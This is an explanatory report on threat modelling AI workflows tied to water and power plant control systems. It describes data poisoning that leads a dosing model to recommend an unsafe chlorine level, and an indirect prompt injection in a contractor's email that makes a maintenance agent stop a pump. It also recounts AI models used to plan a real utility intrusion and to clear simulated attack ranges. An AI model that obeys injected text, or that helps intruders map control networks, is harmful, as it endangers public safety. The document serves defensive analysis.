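# Threat modelling for AI workflows connected to operational systems in critical infrastructure

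## What is an operationally connected AI workflow, and what is a threat model of one?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and valves. Water treatment works, power stations, electricity grids, pipelines and railways rely on it. Governments class most of these services as critical infrastructure, partly because a failure in one can spread to the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its September 2023 guide to OT security. Losing a microwave link on a transmission grid could take a large generating unit offline and cause a widespread blackout that affects refineries and water treatment.

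Engineers in these industries have long used statistical models. Operators now also send plant data to machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by engineers, and to large language models, which generate text in response to text. An operationally connected AI workflow is a chain of data, models, people and software in which an AI output can change what OT does, directly or through a person. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow's water demand is part of such a workflow if operators or software use the forecast to choose which pumps run, but a chatbot that drafts the utility's press releases is not.

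A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, which paths they could take, what could result, and what the operator does about each path. Building one for an AI workflow requires some knowledge of how a plant works.

### One control loop

A hypothetical waterworks adds chlorine to drinking water. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine level and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer. The controller compares the reading with its setpoint, the target value, say 1.0 milligram per litre. If the reading is low, the controller sends a command to an actuator, here a dosing pump, which speeds up. The next reading shows the effect, and the cycle repeats. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such loops.

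An operator supervises the loop through a screen called a human-machine interface. The screen shows the current state and recent history of the process, and the operator can use it to change the setpoint.

Loops can also be nested, with the output of an outer loop becoming the setpoint of an inner one. AI often takes the place of the outer loop. For example, a model may propose or write a new chlorine target while the controller stays unchanged. The controller then holds chlorine at whatever target it receives, and nothing in the loop checks whether that target is sensible unless an engineer has added a check.

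### From the pump to the office

A real plant has hundreds of these loops and several layers of computers above them. The Purdue model, the usual map of these systems, sorts them into levels by distance from the physical process. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and controllers are at level 1. Level 2 holds the screens and software that operators use to supervise one part of the process, and level 3 holds the systems that serve the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and company networks, with email and accounts.

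Level 3 includes the historian, the database that stores the plant's measurements over time. AI workflows often use its data because it already holds years of readings in one place. The historian is also a common point of contact with outsiders. POWER's May 2026 trade-press article *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* mentions utilities whose historians send real-time feeds to third parties.

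Many operators place a buffer network, or demilitarized zone, between the plant and office networks. Plant systems send data to the buffer and office systems collect it from there, so neither side needs a direct connection to the other. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow traffic only between neighbouring levels, which stops an office computer at level 4 from communicating directly with a controller at level 1. A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter because it lets data pass in only one direction.

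A safety instrumented system brings a process to a safe state when the process reaches a dangerous limit. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the control system so that a failure in one would leave the other working. Some newer products combine the two or let them exchange data, so an analyst has to find out which design a plant uses before counting the safety system as an independent defence.

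### Where AI sits

The main official text on AI in these settings is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, meaning software that uses a model to decide on actions and then carries them out. The agencies add that operators may also apply the guidance to older statistical and rule-based automation.

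The guidance places AI uses on the Purdue levels as follows.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
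| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historian | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant and office data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models mostly belong to levels 0 to 3, and language models mostly to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where AI can be used but not how much of it operators have installed. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that more recent NSA guidance, from early October 2026, describes organisations as increasingly integrating AI into OT, but the article gives no figure.

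The guidance from CISA and its co-authors is voluntary and, by its own terms, overrides no existing legal duty. It acknowledges contributions from BP, Cisco and several security vendors, some of which sell products for the problems it describes. Its advice is broad. NSA (2025) announced the document with a six-point summary, which included integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, pushing data out of the plant to a separate AI system where appropriate, and keeping a person involved in critical decisions. The guidance tells operators to include AI-specific attacks in their threat models and to train plant staff in threat modelling, but it gives no procedure for building a threat model.

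NIST may not provide more detail either. It released a draft fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) on 21 September 2026, with comments open until 30 November. The announcement lists new material on water systems, cloud connections and network monitoring, but not on AI.

Later US documents will use different vocabulary, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that the legal definition of AI still decides which technologies the new term covers, so the change does not mean that a system such as a chlorine-dosing model has become more capable.

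### Four degrees of connection

The Purdue level shows where an AI model runs, but what the model's output can do matters more for a threat model. Four degrees of effect are useful here.

At the lowest degree of connection, the AI can only read operational data. CISA's example is a maintenance system that uses read-only access to plant data to forecast when equipment will need downtime. A companion example describes a fictional operator that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and lists the risk that staff replace equipment too early. A forecast can also miss a failing part, which leaves the machine running until it breaks.

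At the advisory degree, the AI recommends an operating decision and a person carries it out. A model at the waterworks might suggest a chlorine setpoint each morning, which the operator accepts or rejects. In practice, reading and advising are hard to separate. A maintenance forecast, for example, becomes advice once a planner uses it to schedule work.

With bounded control, the AI changes setpoints itself, within limits. The waterworks could let the model send any target between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre directly to the controller. Whether this is much safer than free control depends on where the limits are enforced. A hard limit is a bound on commands that is enforced outside the AI, so it holds whatever the AI outputs. If the range is only a setting in the AI software, an attacker who controls that software can change it.

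An agent acts through software tools. It might read a pump alarm, look up the pump's manual, order a spare part, open a work order and call the supervisory software to start a standby pump. What it can do depends on the accounts and interfaces the operator has given it, and one request can set off several actions. Agents that run on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text supplied as data.

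CISA and its co-authors advise caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. They want operators to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, and they say operators almost certainly should not use language models to make safety decisions.

The two lower degrees can still cause harm, even though the AI cannot write to anything in the plant. Suppose, for example, that the waterworks' advisory model runs in the office network on a copy of the historian, which arrives through a one-way gateway so that no signal can travel back. The model bases its morning recommendation on readings from the works and from test points at the far end of the pipes.

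An attacker breaks into the office copy and raises the chlorine readings from the far end of the network. The water now seems to keep its chlorine well, so the recommended setpoint drops from 1.0 to 0.6. The number and the reason given for it both look plausible, so the operator enters it. The controller holds the chlorine at exactly 0.6, and the live reading at the works matches that target. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, but the water that reaches the last streets has too little chlorine left to protect it.

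The gateway worked throughout, and the attacker never entered the plant network. A person carried the command across the gap. NIST similarly counts ordinary monitoring systems as OT even where no wire connects the sensor to an actuator, because someone reads the value and acts on it. CISA lists unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage among the possible results of giving decision-makers false information.

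A person in the chain can also stop the attack. A hand sample from the far end would have exposed the false readings, and the agencies recommend that operators train staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors. But having a person on the organisation chart does not guarantee that such a check exists or that anyone performs it.

### Why plant security differs from office security

Office security teams usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability (the system is there when needed). For operational technology (OT), NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality, and it considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. By that standard, a lock that keeps out an intruder but also delays an operator in an emergency is unacceptable.

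Office and operational systems also differ in their timing requirements. A slow reply is tolerable in an office, but a control loop may need its answer within a fixed fraction of a second every time. Restarting a computer is routine in an office, but in a plant it may interrupt a process that has to run continuously, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. An AI service that takes several seconds, or a varying number of seconds, to respond may suit a daily recommendation but be useless in a fast control loop.

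OT equipment also lasts much longer than office computers, typically 10 to 15 years and sometimes more than 20, compared with three to five. Many older controllers cannot run anti-malware software, and some no longer receive security fixes from their makers. An AI project may thus connect a model that its supplier updates every few months to a controller that is a decade older and accepts any well-formed command. The controller's designers never planned for such connections.

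If an AI workflow runs in a vendor's cloud, its threat model should include losing access to the AI as well as getting bad advice from it. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks infrastructure operators to plan for a conflict in which attackers are already inside their networks and outside connections are gone. POWER reports that operators should be able to run safely for weeks to months while cut off. A utility whose staff depend on a cloud model for dosing or pump schedules has to be able to work without it for that long.

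### The vocabulary of a threat model

An asset is anything whose loss or misuse would matter. At the waterworks, the assets include safe water, the dosing equipment, the historian's readings, the model, the operator's login and the staff's ability to run the plant by hand. Some assets matter partly because an attacker could learn from them. CISA warns, for example, that gathering operational data in one place for an AI system can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect.

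The adversary is anyone who might attack on purpose. An analyst describes an adversary by its aims, skills and starting access, because a foreign intelligence service and a dismissed contractor with a working password call for different defences.

An attack path is the sequence of steps from the attacker's first access to a harmful result. In the chlorine example, the path ran from the office network to the historian copy, then through the model, the recommendation, the operator and the setpoint to the pump. Writing out the steps shows the places where a defender could stop the attack. It also keeps the analyst from stopping at "the attacker alters the data" without tracing the harm that results.

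A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. The buffer network marks one, and so does the connection to a vendor's cloud. There is also a trust boundary where the operator accepts a recommendation, though few network diagrams would show it. When the operator accepts, a number from a less trusted system becomes a command from a trusted person, and every system below treats it as a trusted command.

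Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. If the waterworks installs a hard limit that blocks any setpoint below 0.5, the attack above still succeeds with a setpoint of 0.6. The operator then has to tighten the limit, add another control or knowingly accept the remaining risk.

CISA uses NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. For deliberate attacks, probability is the harder of the two to estimate because there are few past cases. NIST advises designing against what can happen, not just what is likely to happen. That favours starting with the paths that lead to serious harm, even when their likelihood can't be credibly estimated.

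### An attack is not just another error

AI models can also fail without an attacker. A language model can produce a false statement that sounds right. A predictive model can drift, meaning it loses accuracy because the plant's data no longer resembles the data it learned from, for instance after engineers change the process. Operators need to deal with these failures too, and some safeguards, such as a hard limit on dosing, work whether or not an attacker caused the failure.

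An attacker can choose which error a model makes and when. Testing can show that a model gives bad advice in one case out of a thousand, and an operator may reasonably accept that rate if the bad cases occur at random and mostly do little damage. But an adversary who finds the bad case can trigger it deliberately, for example when a backup pump is out of service, and repeat it at every site that uses the same model. The measured error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from an attack.

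Redundancy also protects less well against attacks than against chance failures. Two sensors rarely fail by chance in the same way at the same time, but one intruder can alter both readings, and two models trained on the same tampered records may give the same wrong answer. NIST warns that the redundancy built into supervisory control systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

Data poisoning, which is tampering with the data that a model learns from or later retrieves, can cause a slow decline in performance that looks like drift from the control room. A team that treats every decline as drift may retrain the model on the poisoned data. CISA recommends that operators log the inputs and outputs of AI systems with timestamps, and give the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator can use these records to compare what the sensor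 measured with what the model received, and a difference between them rules out drift as the explanation.

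## Who might attack these workflows, and what has been seen so far?

For the chlorine-dosing workflow at the waterworks, an analyst would name at least four adversaries.

| Adversary | Likely starting access | Skill | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State group | An exposed device, a stolen login or a long-held foothold in the office network | High, with time to study the plant | To be able to disrupt the service in a crisis, or to show that it can |
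| Criminals | Whatever office system they managed to break into | Mixed, usually with little plant knowledge | Money, from ransom or stolen data |
| Insider | A valid account and the run of the site | Often modest in hacking, high in how the plant works | Revenge, money, or relief from someone's pressure |
| Compromised supplier | Remote maintenance, a cloud connection or software updates | That of whoever broke into the supplier | The intruder's own aim, possibly against many customers at once |

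In April 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that criminals are the most common threat to most organisations, but that states are behind most of the gravest incidents (LBC, *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*).

State groups may gain access to systems long before they use it. According to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the security company Dragos reported in 2026 that several groups now map control loops and copy configuration files and alarm data. The theft of a historian's data may therefore be preparation for a later attack on the process.

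Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that criminals usually have little interest in physical harm because hurting people is bad for business. They can still cause it. If a gang encrypts the office server that runs the dosing model, the morning recommendation stops, even if the gang didn't know the model was there.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and infrastructure security from the Australian research agency CSIRO, adds hacktivists, opportunists and attackers with help from an insider. An insider may know which sensor the AI model depends on most and which shift of workers accepts its advice without checking, and can learn both without hacking.

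A compromised supplier is usually a victim as well as a route in. Many operators may share one supplier's model, data source or update channel, so a single intrusion can affect organisations that otherwise have nothing to do with each other. (A supplier can also add risk through ordinary updates, with no intruder involved.)

Staff who cause harm by mistake are not adversaries. Suppose an engineer pastes a controller fault and a network diagram into a public chatbot, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI because the use is unapproved. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports the security company Kaspersky's view that industrial firms are already feeding OT problems to public models and that attackers will eventually exploit the knowledge that builds up there. Training and an approved tool may solve the problem, because the engineer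 won't look for a way around a new rule or hide the evidence, but they would not stop a saboteur. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm without a hostile actor.

### Conventional attacks on plants

Public evidence covers three kinds of attack, which news reports often mix together: conventional attacks on OT, intrusions in which the attacker used AI as a tool, and attacks on an AI component that an operator runs. Only the third kind is direct evidence about the workflows discussed here, but the other two show who can reach the equipment and data around the AI.

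In late July 2026, a coordinated attack hit US water utilities. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump at the treatment plant stopped, and workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites unnamed sources for a higher count. Officials suspected Iran. Some utilities lost pressure or flooded, but nobody has publicly attributed the attacks to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

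That same month, a small British power generator went offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the energy minister confirmed a cyber incident but did not name the site. The reported link to Iran comes from a newspaper's sources.

CISA and its partners have also tracked a group they believe to be affiliated with Iran, which has attacked controllers in US water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group used the vendor's own configuration software to connect to controllers reachable from the internet and needed no software flaw, Help Net Security reports. The FBI found that the group had copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens. A model that takes readings from the same supervisory system could receive the same false values, so an attacker could mislead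 an AI workflow without knowing that it exists.

The frequency of such attacks is hard to establish because many of the numbers come from companies that sell protection. TechTarget reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, an OT security vendor, counted 57 attacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. A vendor gains from a broad definition of "attack" and from alarm about the trend, but the count also misses attacks that victims don't disclose. The figure is therefore better evidence that these attacks happen than of how often they happen. A group's policy requests can also shape how it describes the threat. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, describes AI-enabled threats to OT as no longer hypothetical and presents 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

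### The Monterrey intrusion

An intrusion in Mexico left an unusually detailed record of an attacker using AI to look for OT. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security published its findings on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit had recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine those concerning a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area.

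Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the tools. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce structured reports in Spanish. Claude wrote the main program, which had 17,000 lines and 49 modules built on publicly known techniques.

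The attacker had entered the utility's office network by January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server hosting an industrial gateway, which is software that passes data between plant and office systems and provides a web page for monitoring and control. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT) and no real knowledge of it, but Claude classified the server as a valuable target and a possible way into the plant. Claude found that a single password protected the web page, researched the vendor's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the operational systems.

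Gateways like these are also a natural place for an AI workflow to collect plant data, so the case is relevant to such workflows even though the account does not mention any AI used by the utility.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, as saying that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". This attack is weak support for that claim, since it failed at a login page. Dragos makes the narrower claim that AI contributed no new OT attack technique but found the route towards the plant within hours, where a person would have taken considerably longer. Dragos also states that it does not currently see attackers using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. That caution carries some weight, since a security vendor has more to gain from alarm. Its main recommendation, better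 monitoring inside OT networks, deserves more scrutiny because Dragos sells such monitoring and an ordinary preventive control stopped this attack.

It is unclear who the attacker was. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) treats the campaign as the work of a single, financially motivated operator, Live Science reports a small group, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. The OECD's international register of AI incidents also lists the case, as *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). A count of "AI incidents" at utilities could easily include it, although nobody is known to have attacked the utility's AI.

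### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to the Siemens S7 series, a widely used family of controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who search for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, then use AI-generated scripts against them. The scripts pose as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program.

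The agencies judge that the activity is likely reconnaissance to develop techniques and prepare for later disruption. They list possible consequences but report no specific damage, and they name no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine makes its own inference that the activity is likely linked to the July water attacks. The agencies also write that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they give no measurement and do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

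The targeted controller models include safety controllers, so an analyst can't assume that attackers are unable to reach the last line of defence. A malicious script disguised as a monitoring tool may also be harder to notice in a plant where an AI project has recently added legitimate software that polls the controllers for data. The agencies suggest checking controller traffic against approved workstations and maintenance windows, which works only if the AI project's connections are on the approved list.

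### What AI can do in simulated plants

Government and company tests suggest that attackers could get more from AI than the Monterrey intruder did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to attack simulated networks. One test, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed the test in April 2026, but the model got stuck on the office-computing parts, so the result showed little about its OT skills. AISI reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts in May. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended at the time, and the model started with access to them.

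On 1 December, AISI announced a harder test called Zero Energy, which despite its name simulates a research company's office network, not a plant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result still matters to plants because the April model had got stuck in an office network on its way to the controllers. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

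In October the US contractor Booz Allen reported that AI models had met all eight attack objectives on an isolated replica of a factory network, including taking over a robotic arm. One run went from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. According to Help Net Security, the models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, and they waited for human approval before any physical action.

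An attacker's choice of model seems to matter. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and some plans assumed access that the attacker would not have had. Commercial providers can monitor and refuse users, which may deter some attackers, but the Monterrey intruder still used two providers' models.

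### Attacks on an operator's own AI

None of the published accounts above describes an attack on an AI component in a working plant. The usual examples are hypothetical. Thapa and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document source the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The US Department of Energy also has a laboratory testbed, Mjölnir, where users can attack energy-sector AI models and measure how easily the attacks succeed.

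The incidents above are a sample, so they don't rule out past attacks on operational AI. Such an attack could also leave little trace. At a plant without the input and output logs that CISA recommends, the chlorine attack would look as if an authorised operator had entered a poor setpoint.

Disclosure is also patchy. A government source said that the British generator was "nowhere near" the size at which operators must legally report cyber activity, according to Business Today's *Landmark hit*. A model that gives slightly worse advice for a month is much easier to miss than a four-day shutdown, and a utility that noticed might have no duty to report it. Much of what is publicly known about Monterrey is known because Gambit recovered the attacker's files.

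Attacks on operational AI may also be rare because an intruder who can change a controller directly has no need to deceive a model that advises the person who sets it. That could change if operators take their controllers off the internet but leave the AI's data feeds exposed. Nobody can estimate the probability of an attack from the lack of known cases without knowing how many such workflows exist, since finding no attacks on ten workflows would be much weaker evidence than finding none on ten thousand. For now, it is reasonable to call these attacks plausible and testable, and to make no claim about how often they occur.

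### What cheaper skill changes

The Monterrey intrusion weakens the argument, often made by analysts, that defenders can discount an attack path because few attackers have the specialist knowledge to follow it. The attacker wanted government data but ended up trying passwords on an industrial gateway because a commercial AI model identified the device. A threat model should therefore treat anyone who breaks into the office network as a possible OT adversary, whatever their original aim.

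Threat modellers can mark which steps of an attack path need access and which need skill. In the chlorine example, the attacker has to reach the office copy of the historian, work out that the model relies on readings from the far end of the network, and alter them believably. AI can help with the analysis and the alteration. Reaching the historian copy still takes a login, a flaw or an exposed connection, so access controls keep more of their value than obscurity does. Benny Czarny, founder of the security company OPSWAT, draws a similar lesson from the Siemens warning in Infosecurity Magazine, arguing that operators should stop giving attackers a path to the critical system.

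A plan that depends on someone noticing an office breach and disconnecting the AI by hand should state how long that takes, because several hours may be too slow. Small operators also can't count on being overlooked, because attackers who scan the internet for exposed equipment will find it in a town of 1,700 people as readily as in a city.

Making attack skills easier to acquire does not give criminals a new reason to poison a water supply. Insiders also keep an advantage because they know things about a particular plant that public manuals do not cover, such as which alarm the night shift ignores. An intruder can learn some of this by stealing maintenance notes and shift logs, and the operator's own AI assistant may hold both in searchable form.

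## How do you find threats by going through the system part by part?

Threat modellers commonly draw the system, mark where the level of trust changes, and ask the same questions about every part and connection. They do this to find where attackers could get in and what they could change, which a list of likely attackers does not show. Software engineers developed this approach for ordinary applications, and it works for AI workflows with a few additions.

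### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows where data comes from, what handles it and where it goes. External entities are people or outside systems that send or receive data, processes are running programs, and data stores hold data. Arrows show data flows between these elements, and dashed lines mark trust boundaries.

Suppose the waterworks has a model that forecasts tomorrow's water demand. The pump controllers send flow and pressure readings to the supervisory software, which records them in the historian. The historian sends hourly readings to the forecasting model in the office network, and a weather service sends it temperatures. The model sends a proposed pump schedule to the operator, who enters it in the supervisory software, and the software then commands the controllers. A diagram of this system has two external entities (the weather service and the operator), three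 processes, one data store and seven data flows. The trust boundaries are where readings leave the plant network, where temperatures arrive from the weather service, and where the operator accepts the schedule.

An arrow shows which way data moves but not which side opens the connection, so the analyst should note that on each arrow. If the model logs in to the historian to fetch readings, an intruder who takes over the model also gets that login. Pushing data out of the plant, as CISA and its co-authors advise, avoids giving the AI system that standing access.

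Retraining needs its own arrow in the diagram. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of an AI security guide from a non-profit that publishes free software-security advice, explains that training data usually exists only where developers build the model. If a model keeps learning from operational data, its training data is also in the live system. At the waterworks, tonight's readings feed tomorrow's forecast, and if the supplier retrains the model every month, those readings also change how it makes later forecasts. An analyst who draws one arrow for both uses may consider only the first. OWASP also advises protecting documents that a language model looks up while answering as carefully as training data, because they affect the model's behaviour in much the same way.

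The people who run the plant should help draw the diagram because they know about informal data flows, such as a spreadsheet that someone emails every Friday. CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, which helps the team find uses of the forecast that its designers never planned. The diagram also needs protection, since the agencies list network diagrams among the data that attackers value most.

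### The six STRIDE categories

Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE in 1999. The name combines the initials of six threat categories. The table applies each category to the flow from the historian to the forecasting model.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example on this flow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another person, device or program | A program in the office network poses as the historian and sends invented readings |
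| Tampering | Alters data or software | An intruder lowers the demand figures as they pass through the buffer network |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can later prove | Someone changes readings through a shared account, and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | An intruder copies the readings and learns when the reservoir is usually lowest |
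| Denial of service | Makes a system or its data unavailable | An intruder floods the buffer server, so no new readings reach the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that nobody meant to grant | An attacker controlling the model finds that its login can also write to the historian |

Strictly speaking, an attacker can only alter, read or block a flow. The other three categories concern the systems at either end of the arrow. Analysts therefore commonly ask three questions about each flow and data store, all six about each process, and only the spoofing and repudiation questions about each external entity. For the small waterworks diagram, that makes 46 questions.

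For each question, the team writes down how the attack would work, what already prevents it and what is missing. Some answers need more thought than the category name suggests. If readings stop arriving, for example, the forecasting software may reuse the last ones it received. The operator then gets a forecast on time and has no reason to suspect that an attacker has blocked the data. Information disclosure can also happen after the data has stopped flowing because, as CISA warns, a model trained on process readings may retain traces of them.

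The answers for one arrow also depend on where its data has been before. Encrypting the connection stops an intruder from altering readings on the way, but the model will still receive false data if someone has already altered the readings in the historian. The analyst has to follow the data back to the sensor before closing the tampering question.

### What a catalogue of attacker techniques adds

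STRIDE prompts an analyst to consider tampering, but it does not explain how someone tampers with a machine-learning model. Catalogues of known attacker techniques help with that, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two useful ones. Both divide attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them).

ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional systems and has a separate matrix, or chart of tactics and techniques, for industrial control systems (ICS). ATLAS covers attacks on AI. MITRE released ATT&CK in 2013 and later adapted it to create ATLAS, according to Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* states that published research or a documented incident supports every ATLAS technique. An analyst who has written "tampering with the model" can therefore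 look up how others have done it and what might stop it. Shared names for techniques also help a utility compare findings with a supplier.

ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in version 5.0.0. A later count from EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. To help users choose among them, MITRE now grades each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research setting.

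The catalogue's coverage depends partly on who contributes. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for the latest phase of work, including five banks, several security companies and the controller maker Siemens, but no water or power utility. One of the project's first scenarios for rehearsing attacks was prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. An analyst at a utility can expect good coverage of the office end of a workflow but cannot assume the same for the plant end.

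### A path that needs both MITRE catalogues

Suppose the waterworks also has a maintenance agent that can start and stop pumps through the supervisory software. It reads fault reports that a contractor emails. An attacker who has broken into the contractor's mailbox adds a sentence to one report, telling the agent that pump 2 is unsafe and must stop at once.

ATLAS classes this as indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside a document. The agent follows the instruction and calls the supervisory software, and ATLAS also has an entry for attackers who make an agent use its tools. The software then sends a stop command to the pump's controller, a step that ATT&CK for ICS lists under "Unauthorized Message: Command Message". Nothing is wrong with the pump, but the controller accepts the command because it comes from a valid account. The pump stops, and pressure in the pipes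 falls.

An analyst using only ATLAS would have good names for the manipulation of the agent but none for what happened to the controller, while one using only ATT&CK for ICS could not explain where the stop command came from. A path can also run in the opposite direction. An attacker may send false readings from a controller, which ATT&CK for ICS calls "Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message", and the forecasting model then takes them as input.

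The chlorine attack is harder to label. ATT&CK for ICS covers attackers who change a controller's parameters, but in this attack an honest operator entered the new setpoint. The threat model should include that step even though no ATT&CK entry fits it well.

CISA and its partners tell security teams to add ATLAS when they model threats, and their example pairs it with ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which covers office systems. A team that copied this example would describe the break-in and the manipulation of the model but have no entries for the controllers, which are covered by ATT&CK's ICS matrix. Many real attack paths need all three matrices because the attacker starts in an office mailbox.

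The current version of ATT&CK is 20, released on 13 October 2026, with a follow-up numbered 20.1. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in the ICS matrix. The release adds campaigns covering attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. It also adds AI techniques to the Enterprise matrix but not the ICS one, so analysts still have to make the connection between AI and controllers on their own.

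The ATLAS version in MITRE's data file is 2026.07 (MITRE ATLAS (2026)). MITRE now releases new versions monthly, so a newer one may already be out.

A threat model should record which version of each threat catalogue it uses, because the names of attacks change. Until April 2026, for instance, the stop command would have been listed as an "Unauthorized Command Message". MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists this among nine ICS entries that MITRE withdrew that month and replaced with new names. An analyst who searches an old threat model for the new name would find nothing and might conclude that nobody had considered the attack.

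### MAESTRO and the OWASP lists

A data-flow diagram can show an AI agent as a single process, which hides most of what an attacker could target. MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent into seven layers so that an analyst can examine each one. The table applies these layers to the maintenance agent.

| Layer | What it contains | At the waterworks |
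|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The trained model that does the reasoning | The language model behind the agent |
| 2. Data operations | Data pipelines and storage | Pump manuals and fault reports |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that plans steps and calls tools | The code that lets the agent stop a pump |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, networks and hosting | The vendor's cloud where the agent runs |
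| 5. Evaluation and observability | Monitoring, logs and dashboards | The record of the agent's actions |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access control, audits and legal duties | The agent's account and its permissions |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | People, other agents and outside systems | Operators and a supplier's ordering agent |

The analyst lists threats within each layer and then considers how a problem in one could spread to others. The altered fault report enters at layer 2, misleads the model at layer 1 and causes a tool call at layer 3. If the agent's permissions at layer 6 did not include stopping pumps, the attack would end there.

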